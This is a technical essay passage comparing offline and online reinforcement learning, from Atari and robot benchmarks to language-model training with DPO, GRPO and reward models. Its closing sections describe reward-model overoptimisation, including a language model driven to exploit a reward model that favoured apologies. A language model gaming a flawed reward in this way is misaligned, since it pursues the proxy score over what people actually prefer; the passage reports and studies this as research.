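These scores are averages on a scale where 100 is roughly expert play. Several short steps worked much better than one long step of the same nominal total size, but very large totals led to low scores with any number of actors.

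The gain may not come from moving the reference, since the average score hardly changed when Choi and colleagues kept all later actors close to the first one instead. Splitting T also makes the first actor more cautious, and only that actor affects the bootstrapped targets. More steps were not always better either. On some expert data, a single step based on IQL's values kept a high score where longer chains collapsed. Fixed data can therefore support several careful steps in some tasks, but these results do not justify adding steps without limit.

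### Layer normalisation

All these methods restrict the policy or its values, and Yue and colleagues argue that this is unnecessarily costly. Forcing an agent to stay near a poor player can keep it from playing well, and the strength of the restriction needs separate tuning for each task. Their alternative is layer normalisation, which replaces the list of signals z in a hidden layer with

(z − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z)

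This limits the size of the estimates and prevents self-excitation, as described earlier. Yue and colleagues report that it let offline methods learn from some datasets cut to 1% of their moves, where every earlier method had failed.

However, an estimate can be wrong without being enormous. In the decision with 18 actions, a greedy agent chose wrongly 57% of the time even though all the estimates were modest. Limiting the size of those estimates would not change their order. Layer normalisation therefore removes one consequence of gaps in the data but adds no information about what lies in them.

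### A billion recorded moves

If gaps in the data were the only obstacle, an agent with enough varied data should succeed at almost anything. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to a billion moves per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Simulated robots had to walk through a giant maze, solve two button puzzles or rearrange eight cubes. Scripts generated the data by making the robots wander through the maze, press random buttons or move random cubes.

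Park and colleagues tried to remove every difficulty except decision-making. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out test goals that might require going beyond the data. The same algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, which is good evidence that the scripts provide suitable data. But the number of arrangements grows so quickly with the number of cubes that a billion moves may still cover eight cubes less well than fewer moves cover two.

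They trained four standard methods: copying, IQL, SAC with a copying penalty, and contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns which actions tend to lead to a goal without bootstrapping. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. In many cases performance stopped improving well before they had used all the data. The largest network, which had 591 million weights and took eight days to train, did better on some tasks but still failed with the cubes, and larger networks sometimes did worse. Nine further sets of experiments, which varied the regularisers, learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, did not solve the problem either.

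Park and colleagues blame the *horizon*, the number of steps to the goal. To isolate it, they used a combination lock with up to 4,096 states and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data cover all states and actions evenly, so there are no gaps. DQN nevertheless did worse as the lock got longer. A second agent used *n-step returns*, with the target

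r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q̄(sₙ, a′)

which adds up n recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate. With n = 64, this agent did much better on long locks. The TD errors of the two agents were similar, but the ordinary agent's values were much further from the truth, and the error grew with distance from the goal.

If each estimate exceeds its target by 0.01 and the errors add up, the first estimate in a chain of 4,096 is about 41 too high. With 64-step returns, the chain shrinks to 64 estimates, and the first is only 0.64 too high.

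This is compatible with the 2021 finding that bootstrapping plays "an amplifying, rather than causal role", because Ostrovski and colleagues studied data with gaps. Their passive agents went wrong on unrecorded actions, so correct targets for recorded ones could not help much. In the long lock, the data have no gaps, which leaves bootstrapping as the source of failure. Their conclusion holds for the collapse they studied but does not extend to every failure on fixed data.

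It is also doubtful whether fixed data cause this second failure. An agent that interacts and bootstraps one step at a time relies on the same long chain of estimates, and DisCor shows that such agents can fail to correct errors in those estimates. Park and colleagues compared only offline agents, so their results do not show how much interaction would have helped.

### Shorter horizons and what they cost

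Changing only the number of steps in the target greatly improved SAC with a copying penalty on many of the large tasks. Park and colleagues also designed SHARSA, which shortens the policy's horizon too. One network proposes intermediate goals by copying states that the recorded games reached n steps later. SHARSA picks the proposal with the highest SARSA value, and a second copying network chooses the moves towards it. This is a form of one-step improvement over intermediate goals. Only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, though SHARSA did not master them all.

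Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten the chain of estimates further. If all outcomes are certain and γ to the power of the number of steps measures how close a goal is, the value of a recorded route is the product of the values of its two halves:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

where w is the midpoint between the start s and the goal g. With γ = 0.99, a route of 100 steps has a value of 0.366, which is 0.605 for the first 50 steps times 0.605 for the rest. Their method, DCRL, learns short stretches first and then combines them. For a route of 2,048 steps with 64-step returns, the chain shrinks from 31 bootstrapped estimates to five. A separate part of the training looks for shortcuts between recorded routes.

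Their success rates, in per cent, are among the newest results at this scale. The four-cube task used 100 million moves, and the others used a billion.

| Task | One-step targets | n-step targets | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze | 3 | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| Smaller button puzzle | 19 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Larger button puzzle | 13 | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
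| Average | 11 | 49 | 55 | 64 |

DCRL's success in the maze fell from 93% to 18% when it learned long stretches before short ones. The length of the horizon cannot be the only source of difficulty, because the cube tasks are much harder than the maze but take fewer steps. DCRL requires that the same action always has the same outcome.

Other ways of shortening the horizon also have drawbacks. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) points out that an n-step return includes n of the player's own decisions, so it tends to undervalue states where the player went on to make mistakes. *Action chunking* avoids this by treating a series of moves as one action, but the number of possible actions grows very quickly. With 18 moves to choose from, there are almost 1.9 million chunks of five. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) notes that chunking divides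 the horizon only by a constant, which may not be enough for very long tasks.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves that some learners lose essential information if they see only short stretches of each game. In one example, a greedy action earns 1 point at each of ten steps but triggers a penalty of, say, 100 points at the end. A learner that counts only the rewards from those ten steps will prefer the greedy action, which totals −90, to a patient one that scores 0. In two other examples, the first move decides the result, but the learner sees neither that move nor any sign of its effect. More data of the same kind cannot help in any of these examples.

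Their condition for safety is that any two policies that produce the same short stretches also have the same total return. The proofs apply to learners that ignore everything outside the stretch. The n-step targets above end with an estimate of what comes later, so they can account for the penalty if the state shows that it is due. The theorem therefore gives a reason for caution about cutting games into pieces, but it does not contradict the gains Park and colleagues found.

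### Do these successes refute the conjecture?

Deep agents trained on fixed data have learned to play better than the agents that generated the data, sometimes without any restriction on their actions. Training on fixed data therefore does not always end in exploited gaps.

Most of these results are consistent with the conjecture as Ostrovski and colleagues qualified it. BCQ, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC all constrain learning explicitly, so they fall under the exception for strong regularisation. If anything, they support the diagnosis, because they were designed to deal with unfamiliar actions and succeed on narrow data where unrestricted methods fail. Layer normalisation is harder to classify because it imposes no penalty but could be called an "additional inductive bias".

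QR-DQN trained on the full training records comes closest to a counterexample. Estimating a distribution of returns is not a strong regulariser, and Agarwal and colleagues did not correct for the difference between the agent's policy and the data. A defender of the conjecture can still reply that the agents got worse with longer training, and that the researchers had to test them in the game to find out when to stop. The defender can also count such varied records among the rare exceptions that "almost any" allows.

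The claim that interaction is "for the most part" necessary is less well supported. If restricting the policy prevents the collapse, an agent does not need to interact to keep a skill. BCQ prevented the collapse this way on data from a single noisy player. Interaction still has an advantage when an agent must discover something missing from the data, which none of these methods can supply.

### Making the exemption testable

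The exemption makes the conjecture too hard to refute, because nobody has defined how strong a regulariser must be to qualify. A regularised method that succeeds can be treated as exempt, while failures still count as evidence for the conjecture.

The strength of a regulariser can be measured, however, which suggests a better version of the claim. TD3+BC's average score fell from 66.6 to 41.9 and then 19.3 as the pull towards the recorded actions weakened. BCQ has a similar setting, τ, which can gradually turn it into ordinary Q-learning. One could therefore predict that, for any given data and number of updates, play gets worse when the regulariser is weaker than some minimum, and that this minimum is higher for narrower data. Existing results fit this prediction. DQN needed no restriction on varied data from *Space Invaders*, but it scored 0.01 on a *Breakout* expert's games, where BCQ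 scored 0.81.

This version would be false if unrestricted agents kept their skill in long runs on a single player's games, or if the required strength were unrelated to coverage. For a fair test, researchers would have to set the rules beforehand. A sensible baseline would be whatever network and regularisers let an interacting agent learn the same task, so that only additions to that baseline count as "additional". Researchers would also have to fix the number of updates and report the final agent rather than the best one, because choosing a checkpoint by playing the game reintroduces some interaction.

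## Language models trained on fixed and on self-generated responses

Language models can also learn by reinforcement. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to them. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The environment only appends the chosen token.

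Several features of this setting should make fixed data less dangerous than in Atari. The model starts out competent because it has learned from a large body of text. Many methods treat a whole response as a single action and train no value function, so they don't bootstrap. The model also samples its words from its own probabilities instead of picking the action with the highest estimated value, which is the step at which the forked Atari copies failed.

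The language model usually receives one reward, at the end of the response. The reward comes from either a checker, such as a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or a *reward model*, a network that predicts which responses people prefer.

A gap in this setting is a response missing from the data. Almost all possible responses are missing, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ responses of only ten tokens.

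### Preference optimisation on fixed pairs

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where someone has picked the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates its own responses and trains to maximise

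E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's responses. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor new responses. The policy that maximises the objective above is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l is then

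−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

This is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset, and it depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other. If training doubles the first and halves the second, the loss is the same as if the first fell to half of its original value and the second to an eighth. In the latter case, the lost probability has to go to other responses, and the dataset doesn't determine which ones.

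Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a minimal example with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain one judgement for the first response over the second and one for the reverse. A model that gives all its probability to the third response, which nobody has judged, has as low a loss as one that splits it between the first two. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

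They then trained language models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts, using the same three methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved away from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. When β was low, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. These models got worse before they had seen any example twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

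The training loss was a poor indicator of the quality of the summaries, much as accurate predictions of returns were a poor indicator of how well the forked agents played. The decline was milder in larger models and with IPO. A penalty on long responses did not remove it.

This is the closest language-model counterpart to the exploitation of gaps, although nothing here maximises over value estimates. DPO already regularises the policy towards π_ref, and the early peaks occurred where that regularisation was weak. As with TD3+BC, the amount of regularisation matters more than whether there is any.

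### The same loss on fixed and fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, designed a comparison modelled on the tandem effect. They used the IPO loss,

( log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] − β/2 )²

which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. The offline version trained on pairs from a dataset. The online version sampled pairs from the current model, and a preference model picked the winner of each.

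A network with 11 billion weights, the "golden" preference model, stood in for human judges and labelled the dataset. The online version used a smaller preference model trained on those same labels, so it had no extra information about how the golden model would judge responses, whereas an Atari agent receives true rewards whenever it plays. The online version still reached higher peak win rates than the offline version on all four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat). It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Both versions eventually got worse with further training.

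To test whether better coverage explained the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new copy of the starting model on them offline. When the pairs came in their original order, the copy made the same updates as the online model and ended up the same, apart from numerical noise. When they shuffled the pairs, the copy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on the chat task, where it came close to the online model. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply once the shuffling passed a certain amount.

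In their original order, the saved pairs matched what the copy would have written at each point in training. Shuffling keeps the same responses but breaks the match, because an early batch may contain text that only a much later version of the model would write.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether low-quality data explained the offline version's weaker performance. They built a dataset from the fully trained online model's responses, labelled by the golden model. Training on it improved the starting model only slightly, and the result was still far worse than the online model. Pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model worked better, even though their quality was lower.

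The offline models were better than the online models at telling good responses from bad, so a weakness there does not explain why they performed worse. They picked the preferred response in the dataset 60% to 70% of the time, while the online models did no better than chance. Offline training also made the preferred responses in the dataset less likely, but met its objective by making the rejected ones even less likely.

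The loss function accounts for part of the gap. Tang and colleagues also tried training only on the preferred response in each pair, without lowering the probability of the other. With this loss, a model trained on shuffled online data did about as well as the online model, so coverage may be enough to explain the gap in that case. Larger models also made better use of shuffled data on two of three tasks, but the gap between online training and training on the original dataset closed much more slowly as models grew.

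Nobody has explained why the order matters so much when the loss compares two responses. One plausible reason is that ranking two texts the model would never write does little to constrain what it does write. Tang and colleagues write of the "fundamental necessity" of on-policy learning, but they also say offline methods need not do worse, because developers can keep refreshing the data.

### Fixed and fresh solutions to reasoning problems

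In the experiments above, a model had to judge the responses. A program can check the answers to maths problems, so fixed and fresh data can be compared there without relying on a learned reward.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for making models reason more briefly without losing accuracy. At each training step, the model writes eight solutions to each question. The method keeps those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and trains the model to imitate them. It has no penalty for wrong solutions and no KL term. Across five maths benchmarks, the average solution of a model with 7 billion weights shrank from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, while accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 72.8%.

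For comparison, they trained the same model on fixed batches of its own solutions. They generated enough solutions for 50 training steps, filtered them in the same way, trained the model on them once and then generated the next batch. After seven rounds, when both versions had trained on the same number of questions, the fixed-batch version had shortened its solutions only modestly and become substantially less accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

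Both versions imitated only their own correct solutions, and the fixed data were never more than one round old. This result is surprising because imitation was usually the safe option in the robot and Atari experiments. Zhao and colleagues credit on-policy data for the difference, but they do not isolate a mechanism, and they report the comparison for only one model and one benchmark. Fresh data did not guarantee stability. When they divided each solution's loss by the solution's length, which gives short solutions more weight, accuracy fell almost to zero after about 250 steps.

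Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, trained on a dataset that stayed fixed throughout. It contained eight solutions to each problem in a standard maths collection, marked R = +1 if correct and R = −1 if not. Their basic method maximises the average of

R × π(y | x)^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the solution, so the second factor is a typical probability per token. This raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 38.8% to 46.3% for a model with 4 billion weights. In a longer run, however, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped clearly at around 14,000 steps.

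Oh and colleagues trace the drop to the text that right and wrong solutions share. A wrong solution may consist of nine correct steps and one mistake, and training against it makes all ten less likely. They found that updates from wrong solutions were consistently larger than updates from correct ones and pointed in nearly the opposite direction. The correct solutions in the training data therefore became less likely too, whereas ordinary overfitting would have made them more likely.

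The objective has a built-in brake, because it gives a solution less weight once its probability has fallen. By then, though, the shared steps have already suffered. Future policy approximation (FPA) applies the brake earlier. It predicts where training is heading and uses the predicted probability as the weight:

π̂ ∝ π^(1+λ) × π_ref^(−λ)

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the probability of the one in a wrong solution has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. With λ = 2, the predicted probability is 0.23, so the method already reduces that token's weight to almost half of what it would otherwise be. The predictions were fairly good. Extrapolating from step 5,000 reduced the KL divergence relative to the actual step-20,000 policy from 12.69 to 0.67.

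With FPA, average accuracy was 51.8%, and performance stayed relatively stable over long training, while the basic method's performance dropped. A KL penalty helped less, averaging 48.4%. Lowering the learning rate faster only slowed learning, and halving the penalty for wrong solutions did not help. The timing of the restraint on updates therefore seems to matter more than making all updates smaller.

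Oh and colleagues also compared FPA with DAPO, a method that keeps generating new solutions as it trains. FPA reached 73% on MATH-500 in about three hours, including an hour to generate the data. DAPO needed about 17 hours on the same hardware to reach a similar score. A regularised method trained on fixed data can therefore compete with an interactive one on such problems, though this comparison doesn't show which would be better after unlimited training.

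The long runs broadly fit the first half of the conjecture, since plain training on fixed data went wrong and a regulariser prevented it. But the model went wrong by losing good responses because they shared text, and therefore weights, with bad ones. This differs from the conjectured mechanism, in which the model prefers an overrated response.

### How old the data may be

Developers can also use data that is neither fully fresh nor fully fixed, by reusing each batch of responses for several updates. This saves time because generating text is slow. Much of the evidence concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

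GRPO uses clipping to limit how far training on old responses moves the model. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the response. It stops raising the probability of a token in a good response once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad response once the ratio falls below 0.8. For example, a token in a good response whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 has a ratio of 1.5, so it no longer contributes to the update.

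*BAPO* (2025) reports that training on older data makes GRPO less stable, causes more tokens to be clipped and reduces the variety of the model's output faster. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GRPO and two related methods, DAPO and GSPO. Average accuracy after 1,600 updates fell for all three as the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. Accuracy improved at every setting with a correction that identifies tokens the current model might equally well have produced. Even at 16 updates per batch, the correction accepted 80% to 95% of tokens, so accuracy without it had fallen even though most of the text was still effectively on-policy.

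*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) goes much further, to a staleness setting of 1,024. Ordinary clipping discarded too much useful signal at that setting, and widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning. The remaining instability came from updates that lowered the probability of text the current model was already very unlikely to write. Oh and colleagues likewise found that the damage came mainly from updates that made wrong solutions less likely.

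A different weighting can also make old data safer to train on. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a diffusion language model, which need not write from left to right. It weights the training data by comparing the old policy with a target distribution, both of which stay fixed while the model trains on a batch. In GRPO, the corresponding ratio involves the current policy, so it drifts further with every update. With the fixed weights, training remained largely stable with 24 updates per batch.

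These numbers are far smaller than those for Atari, where a DQN buffer of a million moves, with one update every four moves, contains data up to 250,000 updates old. Q-learning can use such data because it is an off-policy method. GRPO estimates how to improve the current policy from samples of that policy's behaviour, so old samples bias the estimate unless something corrects for their age. GRPO's sensitivity to old data therefore comes partly from the method itself, and is only weak evidence that fixed data are harmful in general.

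### When a model's own responses are the worse choice

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether a model learns better from its own responses than from fixed ones depends on the model. They used DPO to train several models on either responses from an existing dataset or the model's own responses. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-corrected win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions.

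| Model | Before training | Existing dataset | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, first round | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, second round | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Zephyr's second round of training started from the model that had already trained on the existing dataset. Its own responses became the better choice for training only at that point.

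Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs diverse responses and then, once it has learned what people prefer, needs good ones. To separate these qualities from who wrote the text, they trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than those in the dataset. In the first round, Zephyr scored 13.5%, about the same as with its own responses. In the second, it scored 29.3%, which was higher than with the dataset but not higher than with its own responses.

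They also propose using a preference model to compare the model's responses with those in the dataset, then training on whichever wins more often. With DPO, this rule picked the better option in 14 of 15 comparisons across the five models. It resembles Li, Ni and colleagues' rule of keeping either the policy or the data, whichever is stronger.

A weak model has the same problem as an agent facing a combination lock. If none of its responses is good, it learns little from choosing among them, but responses from another source can provide the good examples it would not find itself. These results limit the claim that interaction is necessary for improvement. They provide less evidence about decline over long training, because each model trained for only one or two rounds.

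Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report results in *CROCO* that favour training a model on its own responses. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO on pairs selected from 64 of its own responses to each prompt. The model improved in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training set-up. When the responses came from aya-3B, a smaller model, the gains were smaller and often vanished. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to the quality of the responses. But aya-3B scored lower than EuroLLM-9B in all seven languages before training, so quality may have contributed.

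### Fresh samples and fresh feedback

Corrective feedback works for an Atari agent because the score comes from the game. When a language model generates an overrated response, a frozen reward model scores it, and that score may contain the same error that made the response attractive. In the decision with 18 actions, this would be as if the agent received a reward of 1.2 every time it tried an action worth 0.5.

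Fresh samples can thus correct the policy's errors about what the reward model scores highly, but not the reward model's errors about what people prefer, which the policy can still exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. Reinforcement learning kept pushing the language model towards apologising until training collapsed, even though it had generated all the responses itself.

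The standard way to measure this comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a "gold" reward model play the part of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold score with

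R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants (this β is not the one in DPO). Whatever the constants, the gain in this formula drops back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. A KL penalty produced no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance, so in that respect it did no better than stopping earlier.

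Tang and colleagues attributed the decline in their online runs partly to the proxy preference model, which became less accurate as the language model moved away from the text in the original dataset. Interaction let the language model train on its current responses, but it also led to kinds of responses for which the proxy had less data.

More human judgements help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse an idealised problem in which rewards are normally distributed and the reward model learns from M comparisons. They prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

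σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit, however many fresh samples the model generates.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gold score grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

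Fresh samples may not help if the reward model is poorly suited to the task. Zhang and colleagues compared their DPO method with an online version that kept generating responses and scoring them with the same reward model, whose preference data was all in English. On Danish tasks, the offline version gained about 0.6 points and kept them, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. They suspect that online training amplified the reward model's biases. They call the result suggestive because it covers one language and the online version drew only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

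The proof by Aouad and colleagues assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. In practice, developers can target the reward model's current errors by asking people to judge responses that the current model writes. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round brought less improvement. Such retraining is the closest equivalent to an Atari agent's interaction with its game, but it is expensive because people have to keep giving feedback.

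A reliable checker provides the same correction with little effort, since it gives the true result for any solution the model tries. Zhao and colleagues therefore dropped the KL penalty, because there was no learned reward for the model to exploit. A checker can also mark a fixed dataset, as in the experiments by Oh and colleagues, so the drop at around 14,000 steps occurred even though the rewards were correct.
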